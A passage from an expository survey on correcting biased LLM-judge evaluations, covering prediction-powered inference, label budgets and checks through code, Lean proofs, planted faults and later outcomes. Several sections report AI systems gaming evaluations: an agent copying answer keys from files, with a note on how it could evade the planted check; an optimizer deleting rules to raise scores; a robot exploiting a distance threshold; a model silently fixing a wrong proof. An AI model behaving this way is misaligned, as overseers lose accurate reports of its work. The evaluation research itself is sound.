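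$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.80 + 0.5625 - 1}{0.533} = 0.68.$$

The estimate is again 68%, but its standard error is now 4.2 points, larger than we would get by ignoring the judge. This is because dividing by 0.533 nearly doubles every error in the numerator, and the specificity is estimated from only 64 outputs.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the developer picks the audited outputs at random, prediction-powered inference has a lower variance in large samples than the error-rate correction, unless the judge is perfect. For yes-or-no labels, the version of prediction-powered inference with the best weight is as precise as any standard estimator can be.

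Another comparison of the methods used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two chatbots' responses. For each of three pairs of chatbots, about 10% of the 414 to 494 votes served as the audit. The 90% confidence intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted method, 35 to 44 with the unweighted one and 76 to 96 with the error-rate correction. The judges were poor, and a developer would have gained nothing from having one here, because the 41 to 49 audited votes alone would give an interval of about 23 to 26 points by the usual formula.

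Lee and colleagues work out when their correction is more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and that is enough only when the true pass rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

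The error-rate correction is more accurate than subtracting the bias when the labels come from a different set of outputs than the one under test. Suppose the developer tests a weaker model with a true pass rate of 50%, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge will pass about 70% of the outputs. Subtracting the old bias of 12 points gives 58%, while the error-rate formula correctly gives 50%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same for every later model, a developer could label one set of outputs and keep reusing the results.

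Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. He compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
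| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Error rates measured for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the judge's mistake much worse, and the resulting interval was far from the true value. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Even the best method overestimated the lead by 10 points.

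Fiedler recommends reporting this measure for each model and the difference between the two. But checking whether two models can share error rates requires human labels for both, which cancels much of the saving in labels. The check can also miss differences large enough to distort the comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other and the judge's quality did not differ significantly between them, yet sharing error rates gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead that appeared significant.

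A developer who can audit each model's outputs should therefore use weighted prediction-powered inference. The error-rate correction is worth considering when the labeled outputs have a different pass rate from the outputs being tested and the developer has good reason to think the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sets.

### Why high agreement is not enough

Developers often skip the correction and report that their judge agrees with humans, say, 85% or 90% of the time. Dorner and colleagues show why this doesn't establish that the judge's scores are right. The judge's bias is the share of outputs it wrongly passes minus the share it wrongly fails, while its disagreement with humans is the sum of the two. In the worked example, the judge wrongly passes 14% of outputs and wrongly fails 2%, so its bias is 12 points and its disagreement is 16%. Another judge with the same 84% agreement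 could have no bias, if it wrongly passed 8% and wrongly failed 8%, or a bias of 16 points, if all its mistakes were in one direction.

A judge with agreement $r$ can overrate or underrate a model by as much as $1-r$, and the direction can differ between models. At 90% agreement, it might overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10, so only a true gap of more than 20 points guarantees the right order. The best models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them reliably from agreement alone would take more than 99% agreement for every model.

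Arawjo found in simulations that high agreement can accompany a higher risk of false positives, which are apparent differences between two systems that are equally good. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when several common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only above 0.99. The risk is probably higher because a precise judge adds little random noise, so a small bias toward one system can easily look significant.

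When a judge grades models that are better than itself, it can even reverse their order. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key. Three better models get the same 80 right and some of the others too:

| | Truly correct | Score against the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 90 | 90 |
| Model C | 95 | 85 |

As with Kim and colleagues' judges, a model loses a point wherever it is right and the judge is wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the questions have two options and every model is right wherever the judge is right, the judge's scores rank the models in exactly the reverse order of their true accuracy.

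Real models don't meet the second condition exactly, but earlier research suggests that a better classifier gets most of the questions right that a worse one does. Dorner and colleagues used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test. The resulting ranking was very different from the true one, though not fully reversed.

### A weaker judge can save at most half the labels

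Correcting the bias restores the right ranking, given enough labels. How many labels the judge saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased method can make $n$ human labels worth more than

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, however many verdicts the judge gives. The weighted method reaches this limit as the number of verdicts grows. In the worked example $\rho^2$ is 0.39, so the 200 labels are worth at most 326. The number of labels needed for a given precision falls by 39%:

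| Standard error wanted | Human labels without a judge | With unlimited verdicts from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 242 | 148 |
| 2 points | 544 | 334 |
| 1 point | 2,176 | 1,335 |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels, with or without the judge. Arawjo suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a judge is worth using when $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4 and too poor to use when it is below 0.2.

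The main theorem concerns models that are at least as good as their judge. Write $b$ for the model's true pass rate. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes, then

$$\rho^2 \le \frac{1}{2},$$

and each human label is worth at most two.

Suppose a model passes 90% of the time. A judge that approved everything would also agree with the humans 90% of the time, but its verdicts would be useless. A judge with the same agreement rate would be more useful if it caught all 10 failures in every 100 outputs but also rejected 10 good ones. Then $\rho^2$ would be 0.44, and each human label would be worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. As failures become rarer, a judge that catches every failure and raises one false alarm for each gets closer to the factor of two but never reaches it.

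This matters a great deal for safety tests, which models pass nearly all the time. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, estimating that rate with a standard error of 0.2 points takes about 2,475 human labels. The theorem applies to any judge that agrees with human labels 99% of the time or less, so a developer using such a judge still needs at least 1,238 human labels.

The theorem assumes that the scores are yes or no, that the audited outputs are a simple random sample, and that the method is unbiased and doesn't model how the judge's errors depend on the question. Also, comparing the judge's agreement rate with the model's pass rate is a fair comparison of ability only when judging an output is about as hard as producing it. Dorner and colleagues extend the result to judges that give a probability instead of a verdict, but only for prediction-powered inference. They also extend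 it to better judges. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four.

They then measured the correlation on two benchmarks and computed the largest possible saving in human labels. On MMLU, each human label was worth less than two labels without a judge, and often far less, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The value stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, although GPT-4 is the better model and the theorem doesn't apply. Using the probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B helped somewhat, raising the value for Llama 3 70B to slightly more than two. On MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot responses, the value with GPT-4's verdicts came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it.

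The theorem doesn't depend on these particular benchmarks and models, which are old. A stronger judge today usually has a stronger model to evaluate, so the judge's ability relative to that model is what matters. The most promising exception is a task where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling from each can also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' experiments it rarely more than doubled the value of a label for the best models.

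The theorem also doesn't apply to a method that accepts a little bias. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the judge's error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This keeps the estimate from drifting to extreme values when labels are scarce. On real data it reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. Applying it separately to groups of outputs, divided by the judge's confidence, reduced the error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, which is equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. The gains were largest with few labels. If the range is wrong and doesn't widen, adding labels won't remove the bias, so the unbiased methods are safer with a large audit.

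### Which outputs to label

To estimate a pass rate, people have to audit a random sample of the outputs. If they reviewed only the outputs the judge failed, as in the sandbagging checks, they would find that 10% of those deserved to pass and would raise the estimate from 80% to 82%, further from the correct 68%.

A developer can select outputs at random and still audit long or unusual ones more often, provided that each output has a known chance of selection above zero. Chen and colleagues sketch a formula for this. It divides the correction from each audited output by that output's chance of selection, so an output that was half as likely to be selected counts twice as much.

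Training is different, because the developer wants the labels that will improve the model most, and these needn't be representative. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied which questions to label when a model otherwise trains on its own majority votes. They measure how much a gold label would change the training signal. As in test-time reinforcement learning, each of the $G$ responses to a question gets an advantage. If $A$ is the list of advantages from the gold label and $\tilde{A}$ the list from the majority label, the corrective advantage gap is

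$$\lVert A - \tilde{A} \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(A_g - \tilde{A}_g\right)^2}.$$

The gap is zero when the majority is right, because the gold label would change nothing. In the example with seven wrong As and three right Bs, the two lists are exact opposites and the gap is 6.3, the maximum for ten responses. If none of the ten responses is right and the majority is not unanimous, the gold advantages are all zero and the gap is only 3.2. The gap is therefore largest for questions where the right answer is present but outvoted. A gold label for these questions removes a wrong answer and gives the model a right one to learn from.

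Computing the gap requires the gold label, so the developer can't use the gap itself to choose which questions to label. Wang and colleagues instead trained two small classifiers on signals such as the spread of answers, the length of the responses and the model's internal activations. The first classifier estimates whether the majority is right, and the model trains on the majority labels that look most reliable. The second predicts the gap for the remaining questions, and the questions with the largest predicted gaps get gold labels. The method drops the rest. The classifiers learn from each new batch of gold labels.

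Wang and colleagues gave gold labels to 20% of the questions and tested three Qwen3 models on six mathematics benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy:

| Gold labels in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the true gap | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by the classifiers | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
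| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labeling a random fifth of the questions barely helped, because the wrong majority labels on the rest still caused training to collapse. Labeling the questions the classifiers chose gave 55% to 88% of the improvement from labeling all of them. With 40% of the labels, the smallest model matched the one trained on all of them.

Better selection explains only part of this. Selecting questions with the classifiers worked better than selecting them by the true gap that the classifiers try to predict, which would be impossible if selection were all that mattered. The full method also drops questions with unreliable majority labels, whereas the two comparison methods in the table train on them. When Wang and colleagues removed the unlabeled questions from the comparison methods, those methods improved. But randomly choosing which questions to label made the full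 method worse, so the choice of questions does matter.

Labels chosen this way are unsuitable for measuring accuracy because the method picks questions that the model probably gets wrong. A developer who trains on these labels still needs a separate random sample to find out whether training worked.

### When the human labels are wrong

The corrected pass rate of 68% estimates the share of all 10,000 outputs that the auditors would have passed. Suppose they miss a fifth of the real failures and make no other mistakes. They mark 32% of the outputs as failures, so the true failure rate is 40% and the true pass rate is 60%. The estimate is 8 points too high, about three times its standard error. Having the same people audit more outputs would shrink the standard error without moving the estimate toward 60%.

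The auditors may also see the judge's verdict first. If this persuades them to side with the judge in half of the 32 disagreements, they will pass 148 of the 200 outputs instead of 136. The corrected rate rises from 68% to 74%, and its standard error falls from 2.7 points to 2.0. The judge's influence therefore makes the result less accurate but seemingly more precise. Developers can avoid this by having auditors record their labels before they see any model's verdict.

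If the auditors are not experts, a developer can correct their labels as it would a judge's, by having experts label a random part of the audit. Dorner and colleagues point out that their theorem then applies to the auditors too. When non-experts are no more accurate than the model, adding their labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

It is harder to deal with human labels that share the judges' errors. People and models may both prefer confident answers, for example, and then agreement between them is weak evidence. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, tries to measure how far an anchor, such as a set of human ratings, shares the judges' errors. The method needs at least two judges and two anchors, and neither anchor has to be free of these errors. It assumes that each score is made up as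 follows:

$$\text{judge } j = t + c + e_j, \qquad \text{anchor } k = t + \frac{\beta_k}{\sigma_c^2}\,c + u_k.$$

Here $t$ is the output's true quality and $c$ is the error that all the judges share. The terms $e_j$ and $u_k$ are separate errors, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of $c$, and $\beta_k$ is zero if the anchor doesn't share the judges' error.

The scores alone give three kinds of covariance, which measure how strongly two sets of scores vary together. Write $K$ for the covariance between two judges, $M_k$ for that between a judge and anchor $k$, and $P$ for that between the two anchors. The variance of true quality is then

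$$\sigma_t^2 = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta_k = M_k - \sigma_t^2.$$

For example, suppose $K = 1.5$, $P = 1$, $M_1 = 1$ and $M_2 = 1.25$. Then $\sigma_t^2 = 0.25/0.25 = 1$, so $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 0.25$. The first anchor shares none of the judges' error, and the second shares some of it.

The usual alternative is to assume one anchor is clean and measure the other against it. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this worked only if that assumption was true. When the trusted anchor's error had a correlation of 0.6 with the judges' shared error, the method made the other anchor look clean, although its error had a true correlation of 0.5. The new estimator gave the right answer.

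So far the estimator has worked only on simulated data. Both real panels that Sunkavalli tried failed his test of whether a panel fits the estimator's assumptions. One was three people rating 431 stories, and the other was six language models from different companies scoring 499 answers. When he ran the estimator on the six models anyway, using artificial anchors whose correlations he had set to 0, 0.4 and 0.7, it returned 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

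The method also has limits that more data won't remove. If all the scores are ratings on a scale such as 1 to 5, no number of anchors is enough to determine how contaminated the anchors are. A prompt that biases all the judges in the same way can make a contaminated anchor look clean. And if people and judges share a bias to the same degree, the formula counts that bias as quality. Afrin and Shihab found the same problem in panels of judges. The test is useful as a warning, but developers can't yet rely on the estimator to certify that human labels are independent.

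### When nobody can judge the task

All these corrections need someone who can tell a good output from a bad one, at least on a small sample. Lee and colleagues state this as an assumption. If nobody can do it, the second half of the prediction-powered formula can't be calculated, and the judge's 80% pass rate is compatible with any true rate from 0% to 100%.

A developer can still state how accurate the judge would have to be for a claim to hold. The judge's pass rate can't differ from the true pass rate by more than the judge's error rate. So if a judge is right at least 90% of the time and passes 80% of the outputs, the true pass rate is between 70% and 90%. The developer can't test the assumed accuracy on the task itself.

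Researchers could measure the judge's error rates on easier tasks of the same kind and assume those rates carry over to the harder ones. Fiedler's biology results give reason to doubt this, since the judge's error rates differed greatly between two models answering questions from the same test. Moving to harder tasks changes the outputs more than switching models does, and those tasks may be hard for the judge for the same reasons they are hard for people.

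Sometimes people can judge a task only with great effort, for example if several specialists need weeks to check one result. A few such labels are valuable, but a judge model can't make 10 of them as useful as 1,000. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, 10 labels combined with its judgments are worth at most 20 labels. Any further labels have to come from something other than a person reading the output, such as running a program or waiting to see whether a prediction comes true.

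## Programs, proofs, planted faults and later outcomes as checks

Some checks don't need a person to read each output. A computer can run a program or verify a proof, testers can plant a fault and count how often an evaluation finds it, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. All of these can show that a model's answer is wrong, however often the model repeats it. But someone first has to write the program, state the theorem, choose the fault or decide what counts as the outcome, and developers increasingly leave that work to a model too.

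### Votes weighted by executed code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* changes how majority-vote training picks its labels. Ordinary majority training rewards popular wrong answers, and some runs collapse. The new method gives extra votes to answers that a program reproduces:

1. The model writes 64 solutions to a question.
2. A second model, the verifier, reads each solution and writes a short Python program to compute the answer. Its instructions tell it not to assume that the solution is right.
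3. A Python interpreter runs the program. If the output matches the solution's answer, the solution counts as verified.
4. Each verified solution gets $\omega$ votes and every other solution gets one. The answer with the most votes becomes the training label.

Write $a_i$ for the answer of solution $i$ and $w_i$ for its number of votes. The label is

$$\tilde{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = a].$$

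A weight of $\omega = 5$ gave the largest gain. In the ten-sample example, seven samples give the answer A and three give the correct answer, B. If the programs confirm two of the Bs and none of the As, B wins by 11 votes to 7. If they also wrongly confirm two of the As, A wins by 15 to 11.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three sets of competition problems, from easiest to hardest. The second column is the share of questions on which a vote among 16 samples was wrong before training.

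| Benchmark | Wrong majority | Accuracy after ordinary majority training | Accuracy after tool-checked training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 35% | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| AMC | 51% | 48.9% | 50.9% |
| AIME 2024 | 81% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

The method did better than ordinary majority training in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For this model it helped most on AIME, where the majority was most often wrong, though the five-point gain there equals only one and a half problems out of 30. The check also failed to overturn most of the wrong majorities. Without any training, weighting the 16 votes raised their accuracy on AIME only from 19.2% to 20.8%.

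Running code accounts for only part of the gain. When the verifier judged the AIME solutions without running any code, accuracy still rose from 15.8% to 18.3%, so half of the improvement came from a second model's judgment. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B verified its own solutions, it reached only 16.7%. Two other models kept most of their gains when they verified themselves.

The interpreter runs a program correctly, but the verifier may have written the wrong program. In one check, the verifier's verdicts were right only about 73% of the time. In the bike-trip example, a verifier that also forgets the last 15 miles will write a program that subtracts only 20 from 60, and its output will match the wrong answer of 40. A verifier with 0.5 billion parameters often copied the solution's answer into a print command instead of calculating anything, so the output matched the answer whether or not it was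 right. Training with this verifier worked slightly worse than ordinary majority training.

The method did much better on logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, where the verifier translated solutions into logical constraints for a solver. Accuracy rose from 52.1% to 78.5%, while ordinary majority training lowered it to 48.6%. These puzzles have only two characters and translate almost word for word into logic, so the verifier is unlikely to mistranslate them.

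### Tests that repeat the program's mistake

Developers usually check a program by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Those expected results are labels, and they are circular if the model gets them from the program it is testing.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a buggy Java program that compares two text objects of different types with a command that always returns false in that case, even if both contain the same characters. A model given this program treated the behavior as intended and wrote a test that requires it. The test passes on the buggy program and would fail if someone fixed the bug.

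Models that are shown a buggy program often write tests that pass despite the bug. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) counted a test as effective if it failed on the buggy program and passed on the corrected one. When models saw the buggy program, only 2.98% of their tests were effective on average, and they wrote substantially more tests that passed despite the bug than when they saw the corrected program. Coverage, the share of a program that its tests execute, doesn't expose the problem, because a test can execute the faulty line and still have the faulty result as its expected output.

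*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests models write after faulty code detect significantly fewer faults than tests they write independently. Developers can therefore get better tests by generating them from the task description before any code exists. This keeps the program's bugs from influencing the tests, but a model that misunderstands the description may make the same mistake in both.

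### Proofs of the wrong statement

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes a statement and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows. The kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the proof, so it rejects a persuasive argument that is missing a step. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether that statement matches what its author meant.

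*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem about sums of random steps, where each step averages zero given everything that happened before it. Because of a mistake in a definition, the Lean version also required each step to be determined by what happened before. A step that is already determined and averages zero must be zero, so the formal theorem covered only sums of zeros, and even a correct proof of it would establish nothing about random steps.

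Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects, and 110 of the pairs didn't match. They searched the projects' histories for suspected mismatches, so this isn't a typical error rate. The best of six models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, classified 82.7% of the pairs correctly. But another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, produced much of the answer key. It labeled the pairs first, and a person decided only the cases it was unsure about. If both models misread a definition in the same way, the mistake counts as a correct answer.

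One safeguard is to write the statement before anyone has a proof, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 Lean statements led by Google DeepMind, does this for open problems. When OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, its Lean proof used the collection's existing statement almost unchanged. Contributors have fixed 291 unfaithful statements. They also prove simple facts about each new definition, since a false result in an easy case shows that the definition is wrong. Human experts review every submission, though models now help write and review most of them.

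In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project on the theory of machine learning, human review caught three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. The kernel never accepted a proof of any of them, but the agent treated this as a problem with the proofs and kept proposing larger rewrites. A person then constructed counterexamples, which showed that the statements themselves were wrong.

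A Lean proof also doesn't show that a proof written in ordinary language is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for a Lean version. At $x = 0$ that product is −1, while the expression is 1. ChatGPT silently used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. A developer who used Lean's acceptance as the label for the written proof would reward a wrong proof.

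Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean estimate requires five, so the Lean proof doesn't check the written estimate. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written estimate is wrong, and the theorem is proved either way.

### Counting planted faults

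Testers can measure how much an evaluation misses by planting faults whose location they know. Suppose they plant 20 faults and the evaluation finds 16 of them, along with 8 natural faults that nobody planted. The estimated catch rate is $16/20 = 0.8$, so the estimated number of natural faults is

$$\frac{8}{0.8} = 10,$$

and about two remain undiscovered. The catch rate is the number missing from Anthropic's sandbagging check.

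With only 20 planted faults, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. A more serious problem is that natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. If the 8 natural faults caught are only 40% of the total, there are 20 of them and 12 remain.

*AuditBench* (2026) applies the method to whole models, each trained by researchers to have a hidden behavior. An investigator agent talks with a model over several turns, using the auditing tools it is given, and then tries to name the behavior. The agent succeeded most often with tools that only prompt the model and read its replies, rather than tools that examine its internal workings. Some tools pointed to the right behavior when tested alone, but the agent didn't use them effectively. Testing the tools alone would have shown only what an ideal investigator could learn from them.

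The benchmark's 56 models share only 14 kinds of hidden behavior, so they don't provide 56 different tests of the investigator. Somebody also had to think of each behavior and know how to train it. A flaw that emerges by accident during ordinary training might appear less consistently or in situations nobody thought to try. Missing many planted faults is a clear warning about an evaluation, but finding them all is weaker evidence that it would find natural ones. The evidence is weaker still if a model generates the faults, since it may plant only the kinds it can recognize.

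Using natural faults that people have already found is a partial remedy. Qiu and colleagues took their mismatched statements from real projects, while some earlier benchmarks used errors that researchers had constructed. But such a collection leaves out the faults that nobody noticed, which are the most important ones for a new evaluation to find.

A planted fault can also reveal cheating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an agent that scored 47 out of 47 on a test of contract analysis. One case had a faulty answer key that required the agent to report an ordinary period as a fatal violation. No honest agent would give that answer, so the perfect score showed that something was wrong. The agent had found the expected answers in saved files and copied them. Without access to files, it scored 68.1%. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test and treats a perfect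 score as a warning. An agent that deliberately failed the impossible case would escape detection.

### Waiting for the outcome

A forecast gets its label from what later happens. A model can't have memorized an outcome that nobody knew when it was trained, and the outcome can expose an error that every available judge shares. For instance, researchers found correlated forecasting mistakes in GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini by checking their forecasts against outcomes, whereas comparing the three models with one another would have shown mostly agreement.

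The disadvantage of using later outcomes is the delay. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 90% chance of happening within a year, and 75 of them happen. If the events are independent, the gap of 15 points is more than three standard errors, which is strong evidence of overconfidence. But the developer has to wait a year for that evidence and may have replaced the model by then. If many of the events depend on the same election, they amount to far fewer than 100 separate tests.

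Results from actual use can take as long, and the model's decisions may determine which results anyone sees. If a bank blocks every payment that a model flags as fraud, it learns about the frauds the model missed but never finds out how many blocked payments were honest. Letting a small random share of flagged payments through would supply some of the missing labels, but would also let some fraud through. The check can also end up depending on the model's judgment again, if the developer has it read news reports and decide whether a forecast came true.

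Some outcomes arrive quickly enough to guide development. The census of self-improvement research by Chen and colleagues describes a robot-control system that kept a change to its skills only if the change passed replays, trials in new scenes and a held-out task. Changes continued to pass, but in 123 rounds the robot never completed the task it was meant to learn. One test counted the target as reached once the robot came within a fixed distance of it, and the system learned to stop at exactly that distance.

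### New tasks and an independent grader

In their October 2026 census, Chen and colleagues examine how researchers evaluate AI systems that improve themselves in a loop, proposing changes, scoring them and keeping the ones that seem to help. They argue that a test of the final system needs independent tasks, which did not influence any choice made along the way, and an independent grader, which does not share the systematic errors of the judge that guided the loop.

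The first requirement guards against gains that come from luck. Suppose a loop scores its original system and 99 changes that make no difference, and keeps each change that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent, on average it will keep about four changes and report a gain of 2.5 times the errors' standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 4 points, the system will seem to have improved by 10 points, but its expected gain on unused tasks is zero.

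But unused tasks don't help if the grader has the same bias as the judge. Write $b(s)$ for the amount by which the judge systematically overrates system $s$, and $\lambda$ for the share of this bias that the final grader has too. If the grader's remaining errors average out to zero, Chen and colleagues prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{measured gain}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{true gain}] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[b(s_{\text{final}}) - b(s_{\text{initial}})\right].$$

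Suppose a judge scores long answers higher, and the loop makes answers longer but no better, which inflates the judge's scores by 10 points. If the same judge grades the final test, $\lambda = 1$ and the measured gain is 10 points, even on new tasks. With a judge from another company and $\lambda = 0.5$, the measured gain is 5 points, and with a grader unaffected by length it is zero. Measuring $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as executable tests or careful expert labels.

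One system in the census improved its mathematical prover and its own graders together. The prover scored higher than a version designed by people when the panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the two scored about the same, at 4.03 and 4.08. In another study, one model was the agent, the judge and the optimizer. Scores from judges rose, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed about the same.

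Chen and colleagues counted how many of 90 studies met the first requirement, and how many ran the whole loop at least twice and tested each result. Repeating the loop helps show whether a gain came from a single lucky run.

| | All 90 studies | 22 studies also coded by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Tested on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Tested the results of two or more runs | 22% | 14% |

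The figures in the second column are probably more accurate. An AI assistant first coded every study, and a person independently coded a random sample. A third reader, who didn't know which codes came from the AI, settled 177 disagreements and agreed with the person in 174 of them. The other studies were not checked this way on these two items, and the AI's codes seem to have been too generous about unused tasks.

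Independent graders were easiest to find in fields where answers were easy to check. Of the 65 studies in these fields, 57 used program execution, simulators or reference answers. Of the 25 studies with more open-ended tasks, 15 combined several kinds of grader, five had no separate test, four used only model judges, and only one relied on human raters alone.

### Mechanical checks and their own labels

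Wahi proposes a way to keep a model judge without giving it the final decision. In the systems Wahi ran, one model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions to raise its score. An early version replaced an entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output became unreadable, so the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5 for everything. These default scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the system selected the broken instructions as its best.

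Now fixed rules check each proposed change before a model reviews it. They limit the number of edits, search for instructions to read files and confirm that the output format still works. The reviewing model can't overrule a rejection. After a change passes both the rules and the review, the system reruns the whole test and reverses the change if the score drops.

Over roughly 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that lowered the score when tested, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. This is good evidence that testing a change catches errors that reading it misses. The total somewhat overstates what the fixed rules achieved, because it includes the placeholder incident, which Wahi elsewhere says only a human audit caught.

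A fixed rule also can't correct a wrong label. A software error had marked some contracts that lacked required tax clauses as compliant. The agent lost points for correctly reporting the missing clauses, so the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The score went up, and a rule that reverses only changes that lower the score would have kept the deletion.

Wahi admits a similar weakness in the code-quality test. Senior engineers scored 15 of its 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their scores labeled the other 39, because the alternative was no benchmark. Wahi reports that making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the labels from 42.6% to 51.9%. For most of the directories, the higher agreement means only that the judge agreed more often with another model.

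The labeling model's scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, on a five-point scale, but Wahi had tuned the model on those same engineers' scores. In a separate experiment, a judge tuned on 15 directories matched 80% of their labels but only 51.9% across all 54. The labeling model may also have done worse on new directories, but Wahi can't tell without engineers' scores for the other 39.
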